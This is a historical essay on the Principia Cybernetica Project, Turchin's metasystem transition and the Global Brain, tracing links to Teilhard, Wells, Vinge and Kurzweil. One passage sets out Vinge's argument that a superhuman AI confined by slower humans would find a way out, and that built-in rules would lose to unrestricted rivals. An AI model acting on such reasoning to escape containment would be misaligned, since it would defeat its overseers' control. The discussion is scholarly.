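# The Principia Cybernetica Project and the Global Brain in the History of Singularity Thinking

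## The project and the older ideas it drew on

The Principia Cybernetica Project was an international collaboration, begun in 1989, to build a complete philosophy from the theory of evolution and from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, organisms and societies. Its members planned to develop the philosophy together over the Internet. Valentin Turchin, a Soviet computer scientist living in New York, founded the project with Cliff Joslyn, an American systems theorist. Francis Heylighen, a Belgian physicist and cognitive scientist, joined in 1990 and kept its website going from Brussels. The project's most lasting idea is the Global Brain, the network of people, computers and shared knowledge seen as one system that learns and solves problems.

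The project belongs to the history of singularity thinking because its founders expected technology to bring about minds above the human level. In this literature, a singularity is a point in history past which extrapolation from the past fails. For the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, it is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Most later writers have expected superintelligence, an intelligence far beyond that of any human being, to arise in a machine, so they worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. In the manifesto that launched the project, Turchin and Joslyn instead foresaw the physical integration of individuals into "human super-beings".

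### Founding and history

Turchin had been one of the Soviet Union's leading computer specialists and had created Refal, a widely used programming language. In the foreword to Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Loren Graham, a historian of Soviet science, describes how Turchin lost his position. Turchin signed letters in 1968 against the crackdown on dissidents. His institute demoted him for defending the physicist Andrei Sakharov in September 1973, then dismissed him in July 1974. Other institutes would not hire him. A Soviet publishing house had accepted his book but then dropped it, so it first came out in New York.

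Its central concept is the metasystem transition, the step in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control. The book compares society to a multicellular organism, but Turchin warned in it that a vulgar version of the comparison could lead to a totalitarian state. He had lived in such a state himself, and his politics forced him to emigrate to the United States in 1977, as the Principia Cybernetica editors record in their history of the project.

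Turchin wanted to turn his theory into a full philosophical system with many authors, but he had no good way to organise the work. Joslyn (1986) had reviewed Turchin's books, including *The Phenomenon of Science*, and praised them as great works of systems science, but complained that Turchin wrote about "Nature" as though it had tasks to carry out. After the two came into contact in 1987, Joslyn suggested a network of linked texts that contributors would write and discuss by electronic mail. In the autumn of 1989 he began posting the founding documents on CYBSYS-L, a mailing list on cybernetics and systems. The manifesto was deliberately provocative in tone and started a heated argument, after which the editors chose their words more carefully. Heylighen, who had been developing a very similar philosophy, sent detailed comments and became the third editor in the spring of 1990.

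The project took its name from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell applied mathematical methods to the foundations of mathematics. The Principia Cybernetica editors proposed to apply cybernetic tools to cybernetics in the same way. They intended their system to answer questions such as "Where do I come from?" and to supply an ethics with survival and the continuation of evolution as its supreme values. They held a five-day workshop in Brussels in July 1991 and opened a mailing list that grew to more than 100 participants. In July 1993 they put up a web server, the first in Belgium, which was handling about 8,000 requests a day by 1998.

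The project had readers but did not become a movement in philosophy. Goertzel (2000), in *The Principia Cybernetica Project*, called the site great and popular but saw no renaissance of cybernetic thought. He wrote that most of the ideas on the site had been there from the start, though some were now better explained. The exception was the Global Brain, which the discussions had developed further. Goertzel, an American mathematician, was sympathetic to the project and had founded a discussion group on the Global Brain with Heylighen. Heylighen now describes the project as "essentially dormant" since Turchin's death, though he still works on the Global Brain in Brussels.

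### Teilhard, Wells and Russell

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, gave the fullest earlier account of humanity growing into a single mind. It rests on what he called the law of complexity-consciousness, which holds that consciousness rises with complexity, from atoms to human beings. He considered a thing more complex the more parts it has, the more tightly they are organised, and the more numerous and varied the links between them. If the law holds at every scale, a humanity with dense enough connections should be more conscious than any of its members. In a sympathetic reading, *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, the philosopher Steinhart (2008) drops the lower end of the scale, because the idea that particles have minds is hard to defend, and substitutes computation for consciousness throughout.

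In his 1947 essay *The Formation of the Noosphere*, Teilhard de Chardin applied the law to the planet. He argued that before humans, evolution only spread apart, as each line of animals specialised and branched again. Humans broke this pattern because they can reflect, which means they not only know, as animals do, but know that they know. This lets them communicate and combine, so their branches fold back toward one another and, because they live on a closed sphere, eventually wrap the Earth. The result is the noosphere, "an envelope of thinking substance" above the layer of living things.

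Sources differ on who coined the word "noosphere." Teilhard wrote that he did. Heylighen credited the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky in Principia Cybernetica's *References on the Global Brain / Superorganism*, a reading list he began compiling in 1996. The P2P Foundation wiki attributes the idea to Teilhard, Vernadsky and the philosopher Édouard Le Roy. The three met through Vernadsky's lectures in Paris.

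Teilhard compared the noosphere to an organism and listed its organs. The first was made up of schools, libraries and laws, which he thought carried its heredity, since people now inherit far more through education than through their genes. The second was machinery. He thought that no one invented alone any more and that all the world's devices were growing into one mechanism around the globe. The third was a brain, for which he pointed to radio, television, the new electronic computers and the hundreds of thousands of people doing research. He even welcomed unemployment, because machines that displaced workers would free them to think. He conceded that people, unlike neurons, think on their own, and that no centre of superhuman consciousness had yet appeared.

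He did not foresee AI systems more capable than a single human brain, according to the American author Robert Wright, whose book *The God Test* was reviewed in Undark (2026). Wright wants to keep the idea of the noosphere and count such systems among its neurons.

Teilhard expected the process to have an end point: "Every cone has an apex." Humanity would grow more unanimous until its thought gathered round a single focal point, which he reckoned might take several million years. Consciousness would then break out of space and time toward an "ultra-center" that preserves whatever is irreplaceable in the world. He brings in God at this stage of the essay. Elsewhere he called this final state the Omega Point, which Birx (2015), in *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, counts among the four major ideas of his system.

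Steinhart thinks Teilhard was "almost surely the first" to discuss technology accelerating toward a singularity. That claim depends heavily on Steinhart's method of restating Teilhard in modern computing terms. Teilhard did write that machines were speeding up their own multiplication. But on Steinhart's own reading, Teilhard's critical point was the *parousia*, the return of Christ, understood as a biological change, and it would come well after humanity had fused with its technology.

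The essay's biology has also aged badly. In *Teilhard's Formation of the Noosphere*, Vidal (2021), working at Heylighen's research centre, went through the essay line by line and found it committed to orthogenesis, the discarded theory that a built-in tendency drives species toward perfection. Vidal also noted that Teilhard explains only in a parenthesis why evolution should favour cohesive groups, though biologists needed long and sophisticated arguments to make the idea respectable. Wilson et al. (2023), in *Re-introducing Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*, are more favourable, crediting him with treating human culture as an evolutionary process in its own right, contrary to the trend in mid-century biology.

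The English novelist H.G. Wells took a more practical approach in *World Brain* (1938), proposing a permanent world encyclopaedia. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) quotes his description of its core, a synthesis of the world's bibliographies and indexed archives, with "a great number of workers" perpetually improving the index. Anyone could consult this planetary memory, and Wells thought the common understanding it gave people would lead to world peace. He speculated that it might use filing systems, microfilm and the telephone.

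Wells proposed an institution for knowledge whose staff and readers would do the thinking, not a machine that could think. His own wording blurred this distinction. For example, he told an audience that they were seeing the beginnings of "a sort of cerebrum for humanity" (excerpted in The Marginalian, 2022). Heylighen's reading list blurs it further by crediting him with "a kind of global consciousness". The Belgian Paul Otlet, a founder of information science, came closer to describing the machinery in 1935, when he imagined a system that would record everything as it happened and let people call up any passage on a screen from their armchairs.

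Heylighen credits the expression "global brain" to Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, who used it in the subtitle of his book *The Awakening Earth* (1982). (The project's reading list has the title *The Global Brain* and the date 1983, probably for another edition.) Russell started from the living systems theory of the American scientist James Grier Miller. In this theory, any living system, whether a cell or a society, must process resources and information, protect itself, learn and make decisions. Russell used the theory to show how closely global society resembles an organism. He hoped that meditation and similar techniques would advance this organism's mental development by bringing people into deeper synergy.

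There was also an argument from numbers. The brain was thought to have ten billion neurons, and the Earth would soon have almost ten billion people. Complex systems tend to jump to a new level of organisation once they have enough parts and the parts communicate fast and intensely enough, so humanity should be close to such a jump once the Internet had connected it. Heylighen gives these figures while discussing Gottfried Mayer-Kress, a German complexity theorist who updated Russell's vision for the Internet age, and then attributes the argument to both Russell and Mayer-Kress.

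He objects that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons, more than ten times the number of people, and that the reasoning is only a coarse analogy. The second objection seems stronger to me, because even an exact match in numbers would not explain why ten billion of anything should begin to think.

### Debts and resemblances

Heylighen sorts these ideas by their guiding metaphor. Organicists picture society as a living body. His main example is the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who did not give society a brain because he thought its consciousness was spread through all its members. Heylighen objects that organicism ignores conflict and tends to suit whoever is in charge. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, for example, calmed the plebeians by arguing that the hands should not rebel against the other organs. Encyclopedists such as Wells and Otlet want a universal store of knowledge.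 Heylighen thinks they rely too much on rational planning and underestimate how hard it is to unify knowledge that depends on context and keeps changing. He calls Teilhard and Russell emergentists, who await a higher level of consciousness. He accuses them of wishful thinking for assuming that a global brain will appear with enough communication or awareness, without ever explaining how.

Heylighen's classification is useful, but he took part in the project and his classification favors it. By his account, Turchin had combined the organicist and emergentist views, the project added the encyclopedist view, and a cybernetic theory of evolution corrects the faults of all three. What Turchin and his colleagues took from the earlier writers is a separate question, and the evidence on it is uneven.

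The evidence of influence is best for Teilhard. Heylighen describes the title of Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* as a tribute to Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*. Graham, writing twelve years before the project existed, thought the parallel "probably not an accident", and the book's last chapter openly echoes Teilhard's title when it presents science "as a part of the phenomenon of man". But Graham also judged Turchin's debts to his predecessors "fragmentary and selective". Turchin rejected theology and vital forces and described evolution as proceeding by trial and error, though he kept some of the older tone and still wrote of a "majestic general plan" in evolution.

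Turchin and Teilhard also had similar views on death, though no one has shown that Turchin took his from Teilhard. Teilhard argued that a united humanity would rebel if all its labour were to end in nothing, and he offered his ultra-center as the answer. Turchin founded his ethics on a "will to immortality" but offered a more limited kind of immortality, in which people last only through what they have contributed to evolution.

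The project's only connection to Wells's ideas is resemblance. The editors trace their plan for linked texts to Joslyn's talks with Turchin, and they named *Principia Mathematica* as their model. Heylighen added Wells to the lineage in a reading list he began seven years after the launch. Peter Russell's book appeared five years after Turchin's, so it cannot have shaped the original theory, although the later work on the global brain took its name from him.

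*Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, an outsider's history of the same idea by Moynihan, covers largely different people and does not mention Wells, Peter Russell or Turchin. It begins with the American geologist James Dwight Dana, who studied crabs and concluded in 1852 that all animal life was tending toward bigger heads. In 1864 he declared that the Earth had entered an "Era of Mind". In 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp compared the cross-section of a telegraph cable with that of a nerve. Moynihan then traces the idea through William Morton Wheeler, the entomologist who popularised the superorganism (an organism whose parts are themselves organisms), to Vernadsky and Teilhard, and then to Oliver Reiser, a Pittsburgh philosopher who in 1946 urged the birth of a "world-brain" as the way to survive the atom bomb.

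Moynihan also discusses writers who dreaded the prospect. In 1912 the French novelist Gaston de Pawlowski imagined a planetary organism that forms unnoticed out of global exchange, subordinates the people who compose it, and has no consciousness. Lionel Britton, a British playwright with Stalinist sympathies, welcomed something similar in 1930. In his play *Brain*, humanity builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara that does all the world's thinking, which is much closer to a superintelligent machine than anything in Wells's encyclopaedia.

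Many thinkers in this tradition were confident about where evolution was heading, a confidence Moynihan distrusts. Dana assumed it was heading toward creatures like himself, a theory Darwin dismissed as "madness". Teilhard believed that no catastrophe could stop the noosphere, and Vernadsky still called it inevitable in the middle of the Second World War. Turchin was less sure. Near the end of his book, he allowed that humans might prove "unsuitable material for integration", stuck in an evolutionary blind alley as he thought ants were. He advised keeping as many alternatives alive as possible in case the species had to turn back.

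## How the project expected a global intelligence to form

### The metasystem transition

The integration that Turchin feared humans might be unsuited to was one more metasystem transition in a series he traced back to the first cells that could move. In *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, a chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science*, he explained how such a transition happens. It starts with several similar systems, such as single cells that can each live alone. By trial and error, a mechanism forms that controls a few of them, though it may at first only hold the cells together. Once it exists, having more cells benefits the whole, so they multiply, and the cells and the controller improve together. The cells also specialise, as when a muscle cell gives up functions that other cells now perform for it.

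Turchin argued that rudimentary control comes first and causes the systems to multiply. He called this the law of branching growth of the penultimate level. If he was right, large numbers of systems would not be enough to produce a controller, which is a further objection to the argument from numbers that Heylighen attributed to Peter Russell.

Turchin and Joslyn also wrote transitions as formulas, in Principia Cybernetica's *The Metasystem Transition*. If A is the highest activity of the old system, the new activity is the control of A. This let them identify a transition without knowing the structure of the system involved. Their sequence from the first moving cells to human society has six steps:

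| What comes under control | The new activity | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Movement | Hair-like organs push a cell about |
| Movement | Simple reflex | A change in the surroundings sets off the movement |
| Simple reflex | Complex reflex | A nerve net makes the response depend on the animal's goals too |
| Complex reflex | Associating | The animal learns new connections from experience |
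| Associating | Thinking | A person connects things that never occurred together |
| Thinking | Culture | Society shapes what its members think |

Turchin worked out the step from associating to thinking more fully than the others. He imagined a dog in front of a fence. The dog knows that benches can be moved, and if it finds one beside the fence, it will jump onto the bench and then over the fence. But unless someone has trained it, the dog will not drag a bench there, because it cannot picture the bench by the fence as a goal.

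Turchin also put the point abstractly. Suppose an animal in situation A needs to reach situation Z. It has learned that A leads to B, C or D, that D can lead to I, and that I can lead to Z. No single action leads from A to Z, so the animal does nothing or flounders. A person tries out chains of actions in imagination until one works, in this case A to D to I to Z. The person has then made a new association without learning it from the environment. Once brains could use associations like this, having more of them became an advantage, and Turchin pointed to the large human cerebral cortex as the result. He presented this as a hypothesis, and he conceded that apes, which will stack cubes to reach food, have the beginnings of the same ability.

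### From culture to superbeings

Turchin held that norms served early societies as instincts serve an animal. Critical thinking then led people to question these norms and gave rise to science. He called scientific models the "super-brain" of humanity because no individual could have produced them outside a culture.

In Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, Turchin and Joslyn compared language to a nervous system because it carries messages between people and lets them build a shared model of the world. They predicted that integration would continue in "width", as cultures grew into a world society with a world government, and in "depth", as some people connected their nervous systems directly and formed superbeings.

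They also saw this second kind of integration as the way to achieve what they called cybernetic immortality. They held that a person is a certain organisation of matter, which could survive even if all the matter were replaced. The superbeing would preserve that organisation after the body died, though the person would go on changing.

Integration into the global intelligence had to be voluntary, and the project's members guessed that only a small part of humanity would choose it. The rest would live on as "human plankton". The integrated part would eventually control the universe, because the members thought only immortal beings could settle distant stars.

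### Free riders

A free rider is a member of a group, whether a cell or a person, that takes the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Natural selection can favour free riders until the cooperation collapses. Heylighen admitted that none of the other researchers in his Global Brain discussion group had tackled this problem. He and Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied cultural evolution, addressed it in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (1995).

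The project's explanation begins with conformity. People who live closely together imitate one another, so the majority tends to impose its beliefs and morals on the minority. A free rider is usually alone in the minority, and people probably have an innate fear of ostracism, so the whole group comes to follow the same rules. Groups whose rules promote cooperation then outcompete the others, and the cooperating groups grow larger as communication spreads globally.

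The competition between groups is essential because conformity alone does not favour good rules. Campbell wrote in *A Naturalistic Theory of Archaic Moral Orders* that conformity makes groups uniform in useless beliefs as well as useful ones. Selection can work only because each group is uniform inside and different from its neighbours. Insect societies depend on a similar process. According to Principia Cybernetica, the survival or death of whole nests keeps the insects' chemical signals coordinated, and each nest's distinctive odour stops individuals from moving to another.

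A planetary society would have no rival. The global communication that Heylighen counts on to spread cooperation would also reduce the differences between groups. Conformity would then preserve whatever rules the majority held when the groups merged, and no other group would be left to do better. A variant by the Australian evolutionist John Stewart has the same weakness. In his example, a warlord who seized a community to exploit it learns to protect it from free riders, because otherwise rival warlords would displace him. A ruler of the whole planet would have no rivals to give him that incentive.

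This problem has partial solutions. Courts, police and markets that developed under earlier competition could survive the merger, and cities or firms could go on competing within a world society. But competition between the parts does not protect what they all share, since a country may gain an advantage over its rivals by polluting the common atmosphere. In *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View*, Heylighen (2000) named the conflict between the interests of individuals, societies and the planet as the main remaining problem for his ethics. The 1995 argument can therefore explain how cooperating groups grew, but not what would keep a single global group cooperative.

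Heylighen's case is stronger for knowledge. A person who shares a fact still has it, and someone who publishes on the web may gain a reputation and receive corrections and suggestions. If sharing takes no extra effort, a person saves nothing by refusing to contribute. This is why the web became so important to his version of the theory.

### A web that learns

People can coordinate without a plan or a manager if each leaves traces in a shared medium that prompt others to act. This is called stigmergy. Heylighen's main example is Wikipedia, where an unfinished article prompts readers to improve it. He and his doctoral student Johan Bollen wanted to use a less visible trace, the path a reader takes through the web. They proposed strengthening links between pages in the same way that the brain strengthens connections between neurons that fire in close succession.

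Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, used three rules:

- Frequency: when a reader follows a link from A to B, that link gains 1.
- Transitivity: when a reader goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- Symmetry: when a reader goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

In a simple example, the links between three pages, Coffee, Caffeine and Sleep, all start with a weight of zero. Four readers go from Coffee to Caffeine and then to Sleep. Although none of them went directly from Coffee to Sleep, that link now has a weight of 2, which may be enough for it to appear on the Coffee page. If it does, six more readers might use it.

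| Link | After four readers take the long route | After six more take the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee to Caffeine | 4 | 4 |
| Caffeine to Sleep | 4 | 4 |
| Coffee to Sleep | 2 | 8 |
| Caffeine to Coffee | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sleep to Caffeine | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sleep to Coffee | 0 | 1.8 |

The shortcut now ranks above the link to Caffeine, so one step in effect replaces two. The old links have dropped in rank but kept their weight. In *Adaptive hypertext network*, a Principia Cybernetica proposal first drafted in March 1994, Bollen and Heylighen had also planned to delete weak links and occasionally add random ones, but they ran the experiment without either feature.

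### The adaptive hypertext experiment

Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time, with volunteers recruited through newsgroups and mailing lists. The pages were the 150 most frequent nouns in a large collection of English texts, with small random weights on all the links between them. A visitor saw one noun and a list of the ten nouns with the strongest links from it, and could ask for ten more. The visitor then chose the most closely related noun and moved to its page. Only the second run used the symmetry rule.

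They estimated that each run drew about 600 people. Bollen and Heylighen's *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models* gives 4,600 requests for the first run and at least 6,000 for the second. At about ten choices per visit, the first run probably had closer to 460 visitors.

The lists soon became sensible. At the start, the strongest links from "mind" led to "table", "order" and "figure". After 4,200 choices across the network, they led to "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". Most of the change came within the first 2,500 choices, although there were 22,500 possible links. The nouns also formed recognisable groups, such as one for time that included "century", "evening" and "week". Of the 20 strongest links in the second run, at least six had gained weight from transitivity or symmetry before visitors began choosing them regularly, so the rules introduced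 useful links as well as recording popular ones.

The two runs produced similar but far from identical networks. Their word families overlapped by 76%, and the correlation between the final sets of links was 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match. To test the rules more strictly, Bollen and Heylighen wrote a program that browsed according to a fixed map of associations, and used it to train 20 new networks. These correlated 0.79 with one another on average and 0.82 with the program's map.

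The simulation shows that the rules can recover a pattern of associations from clicks alone, but not that the networks people trained matched those people's own associations. In *Adaptive Hypertext Networks That Learn The Common Semantics Of Their Users*, Bollen had called this an urgent problem and begun comparing the results with separate measurements of word association. The later paper still had no direct measurement of the visitors' associations, and the program's map came from the networks those visitors had trained.

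Popularity was also a problem, because well-connected words drew more visitors and so gained still more links, while words outside the popular cluster had little chance to gain links. The symmetry rule reduced this effect by creating links that led back out. Bollen and Heylighen rejected the broader complaint that their method would only reinforce conventional wisdom, arguing that specialised pages attract specialists, who know which links are worth following. Their argument is plausible for obscure subjects but less reassuring for contested ones, because Bollen and Heylighen had no control over how often anyone took part, and the rules give a hundred clicks from one determined person the same weight as one click each from a hundred people.

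One-word pages are also much easier to judge than real documents, and people were told to follow associations, not to look for information. Applying the method to the whole web would have required changing the protocol servers use to communicate. On Turchin's scale, a network that learns associations from experience has reached the level of associating but not yet that of thinking. In *The Global Brain as a New Utopia*, Heylighen (2002) proposed using software agents to do the thinking. An agent would start from pages its user liked and follow the strongest links to find others the user had not known to ask for. He expected that people would later connect their brains to the network and consult it just by thinking, an idea close to the joined nervous systems of the Manifesto.

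### Integration and individual freedom

Defenders of free markets have long objected that comparing society to an organism reduces people to cells and excuses totalitarian rule. Turchin and Joslyn accepted in the Manifesto that integration and freedom conflict, but they thought evolution had solved the problem before. Cells in a body still feed and divide, and the body depends on these activities to live. They thought free creative action was the equivalent function in human beings, so a superbeing that suppressed it would reach an evolutionary dead end.

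Heylighen argued that a more organic society would increase individual freedom and diversity. In his account, a metasystem transition brings together a greater variety of possible actions and adds a controller that can choose among them. He also expected better communication to produce more specialisations and subcultures, even as people became more dependent on one another.

This reply does not separate the freedom of the whole from the freedom of its parts. A body can do far more than a cell, but Turchin himself held that cells lose abilities when they specialise. People may still gain from specialising, like a violinist who can make a living only in a large city. It is harder to see how they could refuse to take part, since the Manifesto predicts that those who stay out will be unable to compete. Heylighen's answer to free riders makes this problem worse, because it relies on the majority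 pressing its beliefs on everyone else. He gives no reason to expect that this pressure would stop cheats while sparing dissenters.

### What the theory leaves unspecified

The project's editors did not fully agree on what a metasystem transition is. In their 1995 collection of papers on the concept, *Special Issue on "The Quantum of Evolution"*, they acknowledged that basic questions remained open and that Heylighen's definition differed from Turchin's. The definition on their website is very broad. It allows a transition in which the new mechanism controls only one system, and the examples include an army formed from conscripts and the introduction of the programming language Fortran. Such a broad concept can classify past changes but gives little help in predicting the next one.

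Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made a related criticism in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010). He called the metasystem transition "largely qualitative" as a model of the singularity, and wrote that the transition is undefined without a detailed model of how the subsystems behave. For a global brain, such a model would have to describe when people cooperate, cheat or ignore one another. Bollen and Heylighen's browsing program is a model of this kind, but it covers only how people choose links.

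Sandberg thought examples from biology and society could still serve as analogies, but he left open whether similar circumstances would lead to similar forms of organisation. Turchin had not settled how many superbeings to expect. In his book, he treated humanity as a whole as a single superbeing, but in the Manifesto he and Joslyn thought it unlikely that everyone would unite into one.

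## What passed between the project, Vinge, the transhumanists and Kurzweil

In 1993, four years after the Manifesto, Vinge described minds much like Turchin and Joslyn's superbeings but gave no sign of having read about them. Such a resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because anyone thinking hard about computer networks around 1990 might have had the same idea, or both writers might have read the same earlier book. Belonging to the same group shows that people had the chance to borrow from one another. A citation is better evidence, though it may show only that one writer had noticed another.

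### Vinge's essay

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, gave four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks "wake up" together with their users.
- Links between people and computers become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

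He presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium that March and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change to be abrupt because a mind greater than ours could create a still greater one in less time. The British mathematician I.J. Good had predicted this runaway growth, known as the intelligence explosion, in 1965 for machines able to design better machines.

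To show the scale of the change, Vinge compared it with the rise of human beings. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can try out "what-if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Turchin had described the step from associating to thinking in nearly the same way, using the example of a dog that cannot picture the bench beside the fence. Apart from this similarity, nothing links the two passages.

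The second and third routes are closest to the Global Brain. Vinge thought people underrated them because they seemed more mundane than AI. He called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it was very likely the easier route, since evolution has already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. It was also happening without anyone planning it. He believed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and designing office networks as if the group using them were a "combination organism". He thought the Internet was developing faster than anything else on his list.

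Vinge's sources for this differed from the project's. His view of the Internet drew on the American biologist Lynn Margulis, who had pictured the living world as a data processor. Vinge saw the Internet repeating this a million times faster, with human beings as its components. His notes and further sources do not mention Teilhard, Turchin, Heylighen or the project. Teilhard's ideas may have reached him indirectly through *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by John Barrow and Frank Tipler, which Vinge listed. Tipler took the name of his Omega Point theory from Teilhard. But Vinge did not say what he had used the book for, and his argument does not depend on it.

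Vinge was much less confident than the project that the outcome would be good. He disagreed with Eric Drexler, the American engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely find a way out. Vinge also doubted that built-in rules would work, because rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals. Competition would then favour the more dangerous machines.

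Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification would be clearly safer but admitted he could not show that it was. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and they would carry the aggression humans evolved with, whereas a mind built from nothing might be more benign. The Manifesto showed less concern about this. It predicted that people who stayed out of the superbeings would live on as "human plankton", while Vinge hoped at best for "benign treatment" of people who remained unaltered.

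Both also promised a kind of immortality. Turchin and Joslyn accepted that the surviving person would keep changing, but Vinge saw this as a problem, because a mind that grows for long enough may feel little kinship with its original self.

In a conference talk twelve years later, Vinge (2005) moved somewhat closer to the Global Brain. He distinguished a soft takeoff, taking years, from a hard one that might take less than 100 hours, and he struggled to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. Intelligence amplification appealed to him because it might let researchers keep up with events, and because the Internet could bring very large numbers of thoughtful people into the discussion. He said that humanity as a whole was "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom".

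Vinge cited *Metaman* (1993) for the possibility that the Internet might come alive. In the book, the biologist Gregory Stock describes society and its technology as a global superorganism. Stock later joined Heylighen's discussion group, and Heylighen also cites the book. *Metaman* is the best example of a source that Vinge and the project shared, but it came out too late to have shaped the Manifesto, and probably too late to have shaped Vinge's original essay.

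### How the project read Vinge

Heylighen discussed Vinge in *The Socio-technological Singularity*, a page he created on Principia Cybernetica Web in January 1997 and last revised in February 2002. He repeated Vinge's remark about the PhD and the workstation and made it the core of his argument. As computing power grew, he wrote, the team of person and computer would soon reach superhuman intelligence, "or perhaps even the computer on its own". He put this last possibility in brackets, though Vinge had listed it first.

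Some of Heylighen's other details do not match Vinge's essay. He dated Vinge's singularity to between 2010 and 2040, but the window Vinge gave in 1993 was 2005 to 2030. He also wrote that Vinge would expect the doubling time of knowledge to fall to zero, so that infinite knowledge would appear in a finite time. The essay has no such calculation, and in 2005 Vinge said that a singularity was "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Heylighen was evidently interested in Vinge's idea, but he fitted it to a mathematical picture that came from elsewhere.

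Heylighen gave examples of extrapolating accelerating trends to the date at which they become infinite. One was a chart by Peter Peeters of about a dozen discoveries, in which the delay between discovery and practical use shrank toward zero in 2000. Peeters had also used the method to "predict" past crises, and it identified the First World War and the recessions of 1930 and 1974 but missed the Second World War.

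Heylighen warned that such models "should not be taken too literally". He called them metaphors and saw little sense in debating whether the singularity would come in 2029 or 2035, because a different variable or range of data might give another date or none. He still concluded that several trends pointed to a fundamental transition in the first half of the 21st century. His warning weakens that conclusion, since the agreement among the trends may only reflect which ones people chose to plot.

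### Three growth curves

Heylighen's main example was world population, which had long followed hyperbolic growth. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, whereas exponential growth has a constant doubling time and never reaches infinity. The easiest way to find that date is to plot 1 divided by the population, which falls along a straight line. On Principia Cybernetica Web, this line reaches zero around 2035.

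The hyperbola N = 240/(2035 − t), where N is the population in billions and t is the year, gives 4 billion people in 1975 and grows without limit as t approaches 2035.

| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Actual population (billions, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4 | 4.1 |
| 2005 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 2025 | 24 | 8.2 |

The formula implies that population grows each year by N²/240, so a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The American economist Michael Kremer gave a possible reason for this, which Sandberg sets out in his survey of singularity models. More people produce more inventions, which allow the Earth to feed more people. Kremer found that growth rates had risen with population through most of history. But the curve has not fitted since about 1970, and Heylighen knew when he wrote the page that growth was slowing.

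In the best-known version of this extrapolation, published in *Science* in 1960, the Austrian-American cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a population curve that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is about 8.3 billion and growing by less than 1% a year. Von Foerster and his colleagues were partly teasing their readers when they put "Doomsday" in the title, but their curve did fit the record of earlier centuries. It failed within a few decades because people started having fewer children.

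Heylighen later tried to reconcile the slowdown with his theory. According to Sandberg, he argued that evolution favours technology that does more with less, and that each improvement in shared media such as the web makes the next one easier to find and spread. On this view, growth has shifted from the number of people to what each can produce, because parents have fewer children and invest more in each. This is plausible, but it means population can no longer serve as evidence for the acceleration. To support the theory, someone would have to measure productivity or knowledge and show that it is growing hyperbolically.

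The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky reached infinity by a different argument in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*. He started from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years and asked what would happen once AIs did the research. After the first doubling, the AIs would think twice as fast, so the second would take one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years.

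This is the same kind of curve as the one for population, which in the formula above doubles in 30 years, then 15, then 7.5, and so on, for a total of 60 years. But the cause is different. Yudkowsky's growth begins only when machines can do research, so the history of human population could not be evidence for or against it. His curve depends on whether each doubling continues to need the same amount of thinking, and on whether the researchers ever have to wait for something that does not speed up with them, such as a factory.

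Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, calls his version the law of accelerating returns. In its simplest form, knowledge speeds up technology and technology adds to knowledge, which gives exponential growth. Kurzweil then added computing resources that also grow exponentially, so the growth rate rises over time. This double exponential eventually outgrows any ordinary exponential but remains finite at every date. The table compares the three kinds of growth, each starting at 1 and first doubling after two years. For the double exponential, it assumes for illustration that the growth rate doubles every four years.

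| Years | Exponential | Double exponential | Yudkowsky's doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.3 | Infinite |
| 10 | 32 | About 2,400 | No value |

The curves differ little at first, so they would be hard to tell apart from early data. Sandberg shows that a small change in assumptions can determine which curve results. If knowledge X grows at a rate proportional to X raised to some power, a power of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, but with even a slightly higher power, X reaches infinity in a finite time.

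Kurzweil debated this point with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec had built a model, based on Vinge's ideas, in which computers produce the knowledge that makes computers faster, and it reached infinity. Kurzweil found an exponent above 1 hard to justify. He argued that the Internet does not become twice as valuable to him when its users double, because its value to each person grows only with the logarithm of the number of users. That was enough to produce double exponential growth, but nothing faster.

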